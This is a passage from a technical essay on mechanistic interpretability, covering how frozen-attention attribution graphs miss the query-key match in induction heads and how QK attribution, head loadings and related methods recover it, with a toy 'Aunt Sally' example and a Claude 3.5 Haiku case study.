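The source feature $s$ is at position $j$ and the target feature $t$ is at position $i$. Their activations are $a_s$ and $a_t$, their directions are $v_s$ and $v_t$, and the sum runs over the heads $h$ in the layer. The attention weight $A^h_{ij}$ is a constant, recorded when the model ran on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues leave out $a_t$ in their graphs so that the edges into a feature add up to its input. Leaving it out rescales all the edges into one target by the same factor, which makes no difference here.

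One can see what the constant hides by letting it vary. Take a single head, and write $u_m = v_t^\top W_O W_V\, x_m$ for what position $m$ would contribute to the target if it got all the attention. The head's actual contribution is the weighted average $\bar u = \sum_m A_{im} u_m$. Now increase the activation $a_k$ of some feature at an earlier position $j$ by a tiny amount. The contribution changes at the rate

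$$\frac{\partial \bar u}{\partial a_k} = A_{ij}\; v_t^\top W_O W_V\, v_k \;+\; A_{ij}\,(u_j - \bar u)\; x_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_k$$

The first term is the change in what the head moves, and the second is the change in where it attends. The QK circuit appears only in the second term, and freezing the attention pattern removes that term.

In the toy text "Aunt Sally left . Aunt", suppose the vector at "Sally" contains a feature for "the previous token was 'Aunt'". The induction head uses this feature in its keys. The head's OV circuit reads only the current token, so $v_t^\top W_O W_V\, v_k$ is zero. The feature's whole effect is in the second term, so even when the feature is active and accurately labeled, the graph gives it zero credit, however much it raises the attention score.

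The same happens on the query side. The last "Aunt" determines what the head looks for, but a frozen graph credits it through this head only for what the head copies from that position. In the toy example, this is 0.007 × 5, or about 0.03 logits, and it raises the logit for "Aunt" instead of "Sally". In a real model, the graph may also credit "Aunt" through other routes, such as an MLP feature for "Aunt" that promotes women's names in general. That credit would reflect general knowledge about aunts, not the match with the earlier "Aunt".

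Pruning then removes most traces of the match. A full graph can contain an edge from the first "Aunt" to the "previous token" feature at "Sally", because the previous-token head's OV circuit carries that information. But a feature that acts only through keys has no path to the logits in the graph, so the pruning algorithm assigns it no influence and removes it. Passing the information through an MLP first, as in the model that Gibson and colleagues studied, wouldn't prevent this, because it would add another feature with incoming edges but no outgoing edge for its effect on the keys.

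A reader also can't tell from the totals that something is missing. In the toy example, "Sally" accounts for all 4.87 logits that the head adds to the correct word. Hanna and Ameisen describe the direct effects in such graphs as exact, but note that they leave out how features affect attention patterns. The usual quality scores don't show the omission either. Ameisen and colleagues score a graph's completeness by how much of it depends on error nodes. The toy model has no MLPs and therefore no error nodes, so its graph would get the highest possible completeness score.

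*DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell], includes an error term for attention. The term covers only the small numerical difference between the original attention output and the output recomputed from the saved pattern, not the reasons for the pattern.

The missing term can be large in real models. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) measures it in six small masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out tokens using the text on both sides. The token at a blank is missing, so their induction heads match on a neighbouring token instead. The researchers split each induction head's attention score for the right position into contributions from the embeddings and from each first-layer head. The largest contribution came from the match itself, in which the same first-layer head supplies the neighbour's identity to both the query and the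 key. It was between 2.7 and 8.3 units, and no other term reached 2.4. The five units in the toy example are within that range. An advantage of 2.7 units multiplies a position's share of attention by about 15 relative to an otherwise equal rival, and an advantage of 8.3 multiplies it by about 4,000.

Restoring the second term of the derivative would not be enough to fix the graph. In the toy example, that term is 0.974 × (5 − 4.87), or about 0.13 logits per unit of score, the same misleadingly small gradient as before.

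### Changing one word at a time

To predict the effect of editing a prompt from a frozen graph, one replaces a token, keeps every attention weight as it was, and adds up the contributions again. The table compares these predictions with what the toy circuit does when it recomputes its attention. The numbers are the logits that the induction head adds to "Sally", and to "Molly" where that name occurs.

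| Text | Frozen attention | Recomputed attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aunt Sally left . Aunt | Sally 4.87 | Sally 4.87 |
| Aunt Molly left . Aunt | Molly 4.87, Sally 0 | Molly 4.87, Sally 0 |
| Aunt Sally slept . Aunt | Sally 4.87 | Sally 4.87 |
| Uncle Sally left . Aunt | Sally 4.87 | Sally 1.00 |
| Aunt Sally left . Uncle | Sally 4.87 | Sally 1.00 |
| Uncle Sally left . Uncle | Sally 4.87 | Sally 4.87 |
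| Aunt Sally Aunt Molly Aunt | Sally 4.87, Molly 0.03 | Sally 2.47, Molly 2.47 |

The graph correctly predicts the effect of an edit that changes the copied word. An induction head's attention hardly depends on the token it attends to, so "Molly" receives the original word's weight of 0.974 and the OV circuit promotes "Molly" instead. The graph is also right about edits to words that play no part in the match, such as "left".

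The frozen graph makes a wrong prediction when the first "Aunt" is changed to "Uncle". Like removing the previous-token head, this edit lowers the induction head's score at "Sally" from 6 to 1, and the head then adds 1 logit to "Sally" instead of 4.87. The graph predicts no change through this path.

Changing both "Aunts" to "Uncle" restores the match, and the frozen prediction is correct again. But the prediction is the same when only one of the words is changed. Induction depends on whether the two words match, and the graph has no term for this.

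In the last row, the text includes a second aunt. Two positions now have a score of 6, so each gets a weight of about 0.495 and the head promotes both names equally. (A real model might favour the more recent one.) The frozen graph still gives "Sally" nearly all the weight, because it has only the old weight for each position. If adding the second aunt made the text longer, the graph would have no weights for the extra positions.

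Researchers use a graph to describe what the model did on one prompt, but also to learn which parts of that prompt mattered. Editing the prompt tests the second use, so a graph's failure on an edited prompt counts against it. A new graph for "Uncle Sally left . Aunt" would record the attention weight of 0.2 and show the correct edge of 1.00. The edge would have the same source as in the original graph but be weaker, which points to attention as the cause. This check is useful and takes little work, but the researcher has to guess which word to change, and comparing the graphs doesn't identify the features that made the match.

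Several mechanisms could produce the same frozen graph. The position-based circuit in GPT-2, where one head finds the earlier "Aunt" and another moves one place forward, would give the same edge from "Sally" to its logit, and so would a head that attends to the latest name. Changing the first "Aunt" would distinguish the head that attends to the latest name, because its attention would stay on "Sally". It wouldn't distinguish the two kinds of induction from each other, since both depend on the earlier "Aunt".

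### Which heads carried the edge

A frozen graph also doesn't show which heads contribute to an edge, because each edge is only the total over all the paths between two features. An edge of 4.87 could come from one head, or from one head adding 8 and another subtracting 3.13. The graph would look the same with one induction head as with the eight that Singh and colleagues found in their image models.

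This makes the first loss harder to repair. Each head has its own QK circuit, so explaining why the model attended to "Sally" requires knowing which heads attended to it. Kamath and colleagues call a head's contribution to an edge its head loading, and describe both missing pieces as the crux of the computation on many prompts.

Computing head loadings is easy if the two features are one layer apart, because the formula above has a separate term for each head. Over longer distances, the number of paths grows exponentially. With ten heads per layer, a path has 11 options at each layer (ten heads and the residual stream), so there are 11 sequences across one layer and 161,051 across five. A chain of heads can also pass through different positions, which adds more paths. Cross-layer transcoders don't solve the problem, since their features can still be many layers apart.

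Many heads can also matter. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) includes a graph for GPT-2 on the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". The ordinary model needed more than 40 heads to account for 80% of the attribution score, compared with five after further training made its attention sparse. Across graph edges in general, the ordinary model needed 3.4 times as many heads as the sparse one to reach 90%. The example isn't an induction prompt, but it suggests that finding "the head" behind an edge may often mean examining dozens of heads.

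### When freezing does little harm

One reason to freeze attention is that it makes the rest of the graph exact. Another is that the OV circuits are worth studying by themselves. Dunefsky and colleagues froze attention scores in their earlier work on transcoders and accepted that this prevented them from seeing how features affect attention. They still called the OV circuit "extremely informative" because it determines what information the model takes from each token.

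*Induction in Both Directions* checked one representative induction head over its model's full vocabulary and found that the copied token got the highest logit for only about one token in five. An attention pattern alone would therefore be a poor guide to what such a head does. An edge in a frozen-attention graph includes the OV term, so it shows whether attention to "Sally" raised the logit for "Sally".

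Freezing attention is most reasonable when the right position is easy to find. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The prompt contains only one city, and the interesting question is what the model does with it. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues reproduced this in the open model Gemma-2 (2B), where the top answer was "Austin" at 44% before the change and "Sacramento" at 30% after.

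Ameisen and colleagues say they chose case studies where attention was not central, and that in many other cases, not explaining attention patterns made their graphs "essentially useless". In their companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure doesn't measure how often attention is the problem, because error nodes and complexity also spoil graphs.

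Another observation from the Haiku case studies seems to favour freezing. In many pruned graphs, the earlier positions have nodes only in the early layers, while the final position has nodes throughout. Lindsey and colleagues take this to suggest that the model often fetches information early and then does much of the remaining work at the final position. If so, graphs with frozen attention would still show much of the interesting computation. But the method could produce some of this pattern. Pruning would remove a later-layer feature at "Sally" that acts only through the keys, and the graph would look as if nothing had happened there. The pattern is weak evidence about how much work attention does until someone checks it with graphs that include key-side features.

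### Tests that freeze attention too

The main interventions that Ameisen and colleagues used to test their graphs could not reveal the omission, because they also froze attention. In the toy example, suppose we delete "the previous token was 'Aunt'" from the vector at "Sally" but keep the head's attention fixed. The logit of "Sally" doesn't change, as the graph predicts. But if the head recomputes its attention, its contribution falls from 4.87 to 1.00. The frozen test would therefore confirm a prediction that is badly wrong about the actual model.

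Direct edges are an especially weak test. With frozen attention, an experiment is "nearly forced" to confirm them, according to Ameisen and colleagues, because the edge and the experiment measure the same linear effect. The agreement is guaranteed if the researchers hold the altered features in place up to the layer where the target feature reads its input. Suppressing the "Sally" features will then lower the "say Sally" features almost by construction. The experiment can still test the next step, such as whether the output changes when those features fall. For a similar reason, the companion paper treats effects on the model's output as its most important evidence.

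Ameisen and colleagues also disturbed both the whole patched model and the original and compared their responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the differences grew in later layers. They froze attention in both models here too, so the comparison is evidence about how well transcoder features stand in for the MLPs, but not about whether a feature matters through attention.

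A test for a missing match has to let the attention patterns respond to the change. Kamath and colleagues later ran such a test on the "Aunt Sally" prompt and found that altering key-side features was enough to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from copying "Sally".

### Induction graphs for open models

Outside researchers can view the published "Aunt Sally" graph, but they can't run new experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals. They could run them on open models, for which users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, by August 2025, according to the joint review by Lindsey and colleagues. The review's examples concern state capitals, French antonyms, ambiguous sentences, spelling and comparing years, but none is a plain induction prompt. The two worked examples in Hanna and colleagues' description of the circuit-tracer library,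 on capitals and on switching languages, aren't either. The description does warn that such graphs often miss features relevant to attention. People may have little reason to publish a graph that mainly shows one edge from "Sally" to "Sally".

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) contains an induction graph for a two-layer transformer. It differs from the usual frozen-attention graph in that the researchers replaced the attention layers as well as the MLPs with sparse components, and multiplied features through the QK circuits to find the pairs that contributed most to the attention scores. The model was too limited for them to find more interesting behaviour involving transcoder features.

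A direct comparison is now possible on a larger open model, Qwen3-1.7B. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can build graphs for this model with nodes for attention and a breakdown of the features behind each attention score. Their demonstration uses the Dallas prompt. The circuit-tracer library already supports ordinary transcoder graphs for the model, so anyone could run "Aunt Sally" through both and see whether "Aunt" appears in only one.

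## Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Explaining why "Aunt" matters for "Sally" requires explaining the induction head's attention score, because the match happens there. The score multiplies a vector from the query position with one from the key position, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown QK attribution.

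### Multiplying out the score

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has learned features for the residual stream that the head reads. It describes the residual stream at the query position $i$ as

$$x_i = \sum_f a_f(i)\, v_f + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $a_f(i)$ is the activation of feature $f$, $v_f$ is its decoder vector, $b$ is a constant bias and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error, meaning whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The key position $j$ has the same kind of description. Writing $r_i = b + \varepsilon_i$ for the bias and error together, one can put both descriptions into $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ and multiply out:

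$$s_{ij} = \sum_{f,g} a_f(i)\, a_g(j)\; v_f^\top W_{QK}\, v_g \;+\; \sum_f a_f(i)\; v_f^\top W_{QK}\, r_j \;+\; \sum_g a_g(j)\; r_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_g \;+\; r_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j$$

The first sum has one term for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. The remaining terms have a bias or error on at least one side. Elhage and colleagues' analysis of K-composition uses the same kind of expansion, but with whole head outputs instead of features.

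The decomposition is exact, so the terms add up to the score however poor the autoencoder is. If the model normalises the residual stream first, one rescales the feature vectors by the constants from the original run. A poor autoencoder moves more of the score into the error terms, which nobody can interpret. This loss compounds because it occurs on both the query and key sides. If the features carry 80% of what the head uses at each position, the feature pairs may cover only about 64% of the score.

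The toy text "Aunt Sally left . Aunt" shows how to read the result. The score from the last "Aunt" was 6 at "Sally" and 1 everywhere else. Suppose that the autoencoder makes no errors and that one relevant feature is active on each side, both with an activation of 2. If $v_f^\top W_{QK}\, v_g$ is 1.25 for these two features, the pair contributes 2 × 2 × 1.25 = 5. The bias terms supply the rest:

| Query side | Key side: "previous token was 'Aunt'" | Key side: bias | Total |
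| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "current token is 'Aunt'" | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Bias | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

At "left", the feature "previous token was 'Aunt'" is inactive, so the first column disappears and the score is 1. Changing only one "Aunt" to "Uncle" also removes the 5, because one feature in the pair is then inactive. Changing both activates a different pair, "current token is 'Uncle'" and "previous token was 'Uncle'", which can contribute 5 again. The toy circuit behaves the same way.

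The two features contribute the 5 jointly, so it can't be assigned to either one alone. Deleting the query-side feature lowers the score by 5.4, and deleting the key-side feature lowers it by 5.0. These drops add up to 10.4, more than the total score of 6, because both include the pair's 5. Summing the rows or columns gives a shorter list but hides which query-side feature matched which key-side feature.

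### "Web" and the token after "Web"

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already applied this expansion to induction in GPT-2 Small. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the attention layers and transcoders for the MLPs. The residual stream at any point is then a sum of features from all earlier layers, plus errors and a position vector. Their procedure alternates between two steps. The first traces an output back through the OV circuits and transcoders with attention held fixed. The second splits the important attention scores into feature pairs and traces those features back in the same way.

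Ge and colleagues used the example "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in Web", which the model should continue with "M". At the last "Web", a feature that promotes single capital letters is active and raises the logit of "M". One "M" feature at the earlier "M" supplies 35.0% of that feature's activation through the OV circuits. Seven others, which stand for "M" or for single capital letters in general, supply another 33.0%. Most of these contributions pass through head 1 in layer 5 (counting from zero), which Ge and colleagues identify as an induction head.

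A frozen-attention graph could have shown all of that, but not which features produce the attention score. The feature pairs that contribute most to the score combine a "Web" feature at the last token with a feature at "M" that indicates the previous token is "Web". Ge and colleagues then traced the key-side features back mainly through head 2 in layer 2, which they take to be a previous-token head. That head attends one position back largely because of features that collect information from GPT-2's position vectors.

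Splitting the score into feature pairs helps show whether a head does induction by copying tokens or positions, which behavioural scores leave open. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence that some GPT-2 heads copy positions. In such a circuit, the top pairs should join position features. Here they join "Web" with "Web", so this head appears to use K-composition, at least on this prompt. Ge and colleagues warn that their analysis is specific to certain inputs.

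Bias terms can also help explain an attention score. Ge and colleagues found a head in layer 1 that attends to square brackets regardless of the current token, mainly because a bias in the head interacts with bracket features on the key side. A list of only feature-feature pairs would omit this interaction.

Feature pairs can also distinguish mechanisms that use the same heads. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on indirect object identification, where a model completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary", even when the first two names are swapped. Ge and colleagues found that both versions use the same heads but different features. The model relies on a feature for things that follow "and" when "Mary" comes second, and on a feature for the likely main topic of the text when "Mary" comes first.

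### Finding the heads to explain

A model may have hundreds of heads, each with its own score for every pair of positions, and most of those scores are irrelevant to the prediction. Researchers can use head loadings to find the heads that carry most of the edge they are studying, and split only those heads' scores.

An edge between distant layers can run through too many chains of heads for anyone to compute its loadings, so Kamath and colleagues place features so close together that no edge can pass through more than one attention layer. They tried three ways of doing this:

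- "multi-token transcoders", which replace attention layers with features that combinations of heads carry between positions
- autoencoders on the output of every attention layer, with their features added to the usual transcoder graph
- autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, with edges only between neighbouring layers

The researchers chose residual-stream autoencoders because, with the other two methods, reconstruction errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. An edge can still involve several heads in the same layer, but their loadings are now easy to compute, and the researchers store them with the graph. To investigate an edge between two positions, one looks up the heads with the largest loadings, lists the feature pairs behind each head's score, and follows those features backward through the graph.

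The drawback of residual-stream autoencoders is that edges through MLPs are not linear, as they would be with transcoders. The original MLP still sits between two autoencoders, so attributions have to use its gradient on the prompt. Take a neuron that outputs $\max(0,\, a + b - 1.5)$, where $a$ and $b$ are feature activations. If both are 1, the output is 0.5. The slope is 1 for each feature, so multiplying slope by activation attributes 1 to each. The total is 2, four times the real output. If $b$ is 0 on another prompt and $a$ is still 1, the neuron is off and both edges are zero. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such attributions may be uninterpretable or hold only for the prompt on which they were computed.

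The method gives up some accuracy on MLPs to explain attention. That seems a good trade for induction, where the match is most of the mechanism, but a worse one for a prompt like the Dallas example, where the interesting steps involve facts. Many researchers still make the opposite choice. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for example, builds its graphs with the circuit-tracer library and treats the attention computations as constants.

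### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains a score, but the head moves information according to its attention weights. In the toy text with a second aunt, "Aunt Sally Aunt Molly Aunt", the score at "Sally" consists of the same four terms as before, so those terms don't show that "Molly" now receives half of the attention.

Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to pick out the terms that matter for the competition between positions. Someone has to look through the lists by hand. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for viewing attention heads across many texts, points to a kind of logic that a breakdown of one position's score would miss. A head can attend to A when A is present, and otherwise to B, by giving A's keys higher scores. The breakdown of the score at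 B would look the same whether or not A was there.

A large term may also have no effect on the attention pattern. In the grid above, the key-side bias adds 1.0 to the score at every position, which makes no difference to softmax. If it added 20 instead, it would top a list sorted by size and still leave the pattern unchanged. To avoid this problem, *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) splits scores by upstream component (an earlier head, an MLP layer or the embedding) and ranks the components by the standard deviation of their contributions across positions, which is zero for the key-side bias.

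Their method then traces credit back to the input through queries, keys and values. On 100 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 Small, it ranked the correct name as the most important token 97% of the time. It also recovered the three known connections between groups of heads, including whether each ran through queries, keys or values. It needs no autoencoders, but it identifies components instead of features. For "Aunt Sally", it could identify the previous-token head without showing that the head had written "Aunt".

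One could also weight each score by its effect on the head's output. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), which studies how written words in an image can mislead vision models, does this with a derivative. The derivative accounts for the competition between positions for attention, but like any gradient, it would give the match in "Aunt Sally" very little credit.

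### Position

Most recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The score then becomes

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top\, R_{i-j}\, W_K\, x_j$$

where the rotation $R_{i-j}$ depends only on the distance between the two positions. At any given distance, the feature pairs still add up to the score as long as one includes the rotation. However, a pair's contribution now changes with distance, and no feature in the residual stream accounts for the change.

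How much this matters depends on how fast the rotation is. Suppose the match between "Aunt" and "previous token was 'Aunt'" contributes 5 to the score at distance zero and lies in a single plane that rotates by 0.5 radians per token. "Sally" is three positions before the last "Aunt", so the contribution falls to 5 × cos(1.5), or about 0.35. In a plane that rotates by 0.01 radians per token, it stays at almost exactly 5.

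Position may explain almost all of a previous-token head's attention. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a model's weight matrices, instead of its activations, into simple parts that each read one direction and write one direction. An attention score is then a sum over pairs of a query part and a key part, with the rotation included in each pair's contribution. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, they found one pair that drives attention to recent tokens in several heads. The query part is active on 96.7% of tokens and the key part on 99.8%, so knowing whether they are active barely helps predict where a head will attend. The preference for recent tokens comes from the rotation, which makes the pair's interaction strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. When the researchers removed the query part, attention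 to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing other query parts had no distinguishable effect.

This result also shows a weakness of analyzing each head separately. The separate breakdowns would show fragments of the same interaction, and the reader would have to notice that the fragments belong together.

Attention can depend mostly on content in heads that search for a match. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) examines a head that looks for the opening bracket that matches the current position. Only 64 of the 256 dimensions of its queries and keys rotate, so the researchers could recompute its attention from each group separately. The matching bracket received the most attention in 17.57% of cases for the full head, 15.27% with only the unrotated dimensions, and 0.041%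 with only the rotated ones. In a second test, they replaced the key at the matching bracket with one from another text that had a different type of bracket at the same position. Mean attention there fell from 0.183 to 0.063. Feature pairs could therefore explain much of this head's matching, but would explain little of the previous-token behaviour that Bushnaq and colleagues studied.

An induction head is probably more like the bracket head, since it has to attend to its target at any distance. Position should matter more when there are several matches and the head attends more to the most recent one. Kamath and colleagues leave that question for future work.

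### More pairs than anyone can read

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Ge and colleagues' dictionaries each have 24,576 features, so two of them give about 604 million pairs for a single head. Luger and colleagues use a dictionary of 10 million features, which gives 100 trillion pairs.

Only the features active on a given prompt contribute to the score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, which researchers sort by size and read from the top. This works if a few pairs contribute most of the score. But 5,000 pairs that contribute 0.001 each add up to 5, as much as the match in the toy example, and none of them would appear near the top of the list. The top of the list may also contain several matches. On a prompt about an "Aunt Mary Sue", Kamath and colleagues found at least two independent kinds of pairs contributing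 to the same attention.

Bilinear sparse dictionary learning is designed to reduce the number of pairs during training. It trains one dictionary for queries and another for keys to reproduce the head's attention pattern rather than the residual stream. This avoids using features to represent differences between scores so low that softmax turns them into weights near zero. A second round of training learns a mask over all the pairs, with a penalty for each pair kept.

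The method's developers applied it to three layers of GPT-2 Small, with 2,400 features in each dictionary. In each layer, the mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 of about 69 million combinations of query feature, key feature and head. The model performed almost as well with the reconstructed attention patterns as with its own, but this is a weak test because removing the patterns altogether did fairly little damage. Many of the remaining pairs were hard to interpret, but some made sense. For example, one frequently active query feature paired with a key feature for the start of the text, where heads often attend when no other token is relevant.

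### From one example to a rule

A clear breakdown of an attention score on one prompt may suggest the wrong rule. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that, among other things, joins the two halves of a year. The model's tokeniser splits years from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". On individual examples, QK attribution pairs a feature for "776" or another three-digit ending with a feature for "1", which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers put different years into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The attention patterns and attributions had not shown this cutoff.

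The breakdown was correct for each year they examined, but it didn't show what would happen with other years. For literal induction, a "Web" feature pair on one prompt is likewise evidence only about "Web". The claim that the head matches arbitrary tokens needs further evidence, such as Elhage and colleagues' eigenvalues or a test on random sequences.

QK attribution is more useful as a source of hypotheses to test. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated sentence. The tokens alone don't explain this, but the top feature pair joined an Ivory Coast feature on the query side with a Zambian feature on the key side. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambian features at "a". This is another example of K-composition, in a head that is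 not involved in copying.

The researchers already suspected that the head links places that don't belong together. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. That supports the idea of a mismatch, but 0.27 is still far below 0.87, so something about Ivory Coast in particular must also matter.

### Looking for the directions that match

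Autoencoders learn features that describe the residual stream well, and these may not be the units that a particular head compares. Other methods start from the head. A singular value decomposition writes the QK circuit as a sum of simple parts, each of which joins one query-side direction $u_k$ to one key-side direction $w_k$ with a strength $\sigma_k$:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)\,(w_k \cdot x_j)$$

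This sum has only as many terms as the head has dimensions, and each direction interacts with just one direction on the other side. These directions may correspond to meaningful features, which *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examines in a toy model. They don't have to, because the directions on each side are at right angles to one another, and a model usually has more features than can all be at right angles.

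*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses these directions in a method called ACC++. For each head and each pair of positions with strong attention, the method lists every combination of an earlier component and a direction it writes in. It ranks these combinations, called signals, by their effect on the attention weight, then removes them one by one, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. A signal therefore counts only if it raises one position's score relative to the others. To handle rotary encoding, the method rotates the token vectors first.

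The ranking uses integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path instead of taking it only at the end. In the toy example, the slope at the end assigns the match about 0.13 of the attention weight, but averaging the slope from a score of 1 to 6 gives the correct figure, 0.77.

ACC++ improves on a method from *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* that used a linear function in place of softmax. On indirect-object prompts in Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 components and 215 connections. Some of the reduction comes from treating softmax properly and some from defining signals more narrowly, but these totals don't show how much each change contributed.

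Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether the description fitted texts where the signal was strong better than it fitted random texts. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, which would be a problem for induction circuits that run through an MLP, like the one Gibson and colleagues found.

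Still, one of its results agrees with earlier work on GPT-2 Small. When the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", ACC++ finds that four heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the model uses more general cues about sentence structure. Ge and colleagues found much the same division with autoencoder features, so it is less likely to be an artifact of either method.

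Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a match that the researcher already has in mind. They collect queries $q$ along with keys $k$ that match on some property and keys that don't, keeping other properties the same as far as possible, and subtract the averages:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{match}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\,]$$

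The singular directions of $\Delta C$ show where the head encodes the property in its queries and keys, and the number of large singular values shows how many dimensions it uses. In a small model with known properties, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each property as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the properties. When it didn't, the properties shared dimensions and the method could not separate them cleanly.

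One of their tests on Llama 3.1-8B resembles induction. The prompt lists which object is in which box, then asks where one of the objects is, such as the jam. Some heads find the box using the object's identity, which takes up nine or ten dimensions, and its place in the list, which takes up two or three. Swapping the identity part of the keys between two boxes moved some of the attention from the right box to the wrong one, and swapping both parts moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had negligible effects.

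Because the score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues can also measure how much of it each property explains and how much remains unexplained. The subspaces for identity and order may overlap, in which case the split depends on which one they remove first. The method's main limitation is that someone must specify the match in advance, so it can't discover an unexpected one. This isn't an obstacle for literal induction, where one would compare keys whose previous token is the same as the current token with keys whose previous token is different.

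## The matching step in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The frozen-attention graph for "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku copied "Sally", but not how it found the word. Kamath and colleagues revisited this prompt with QK attribution to learn why heads at the final "Aunt" attend to "Sally", and how information about the first "Aunt" reaches the "Sally" position. The mechanism they found has the same overall structure as the standard two-head circuit, but it relies on categories such as "name" and "title", while the standard circuit compares tokens.

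### What the later heads look for

The researchers started with the edges that carry "Sally" to the final "Aunt". Head loadings showed that a small set of heads is responsible for these edges. Splitting the heads' attention scores into feature pairs revealed two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles.

Only the search for the names of aunts and uncles resembles induction. "Sally" counts as an aunt's name because "Aunt" comes before it, so the heads are using information about the preceding token, as the standard circuit requires. The search for any name depends on the attended word itself, because "Sally" is a name whatever comes before it. Olsson and colleagues described induction heads as working largely regardless of what the attended word is, although they allowed that some heads might specialise in certain kinds of tokens.

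The difference would matter if something other than a name followed "Aunt", for example if a typing error had turned the first sentence into "I always loved visiting Aunt often". A literal induction head would attend to "often" as readily as to "Sally". The heads in Haiku should attend to "often" less, if they behave the same way on other prompts.

The search for aunts and uncles is also looser than a token match. This prompt alone doesn't show whether the final "Aunt" needs an earlier "Aunt" or whether an earlier "Uncle" would do. Luger and colleagues later found induction heads in the same model that match "aunt" with "uncle", so "Uncle" might well be enough for some heads.

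### How "Aunt" gets to "Sally"

Kamath and colleagues then examined every edge between the first "Aunt" and "Sally" in the pruned graph. Most of the many edges connected an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and nearly all the strong ones ran through the same subset of heads. It is a little surprising that these edges survived pruning, because a feature that acts only through keys has no path to the output when attention is frozen. The "last token was Aunt" features probably also reach the output by another route, such as later heads copying them along with "Sally".

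One kind of feature pair accounts for most of the attention scores in this subset of heads. The query-side features, at "Sally", are for first names. The key-side features, at "Aunt", are for titles that come before names, and they are also active on words like "Mr.". So these heads do the job of a previous-token head, but according to the attributions, they match a name with its title.

The match between names and titles can't be the full explanation. In "Uncle Bob drove Aunt Sally home", both "Uncle" and "Aunt" are titles that come before names. If only the match counted, "Sally" would attend equally to both, and the model couldn't determine who was the aunt. Position must also matter, and Kamath and colleagues left its role for future work.

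Position may therefore matter more in these heads than the feature pairs suggest. If Haiku uses rotary encoding, its heads could attend more to recent tokens without any feature showing it, as in the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues analysed. The heads could be general previous-token heads that give titles some extra weight, or specialised for titles. Checking whether they also attend one position back in text without names would help distinguish these possibilities.

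The earlier heads write "last token was Aunt", but the later heads read "name of aunt/uncle", so some component between them has to combine the preceding title with the fact that "Sally" is a name. An MLP layer could do this. In the Markov-chain model that Gibson and colleagues studied, the keys for the match ran mainly through an MLP.

### Turning off the match

To test their explanation, Kamath and colleagues chose heads with high head loadings between "Sally" and the final "Aunt", roughly 3–10% of the heads in the model. In these heads, they changed the strength of the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the QK circuit. The heads' values still came from the original residual stream. If $c$ is the factor by which one scales a key-side feature $g$, the new attention score is

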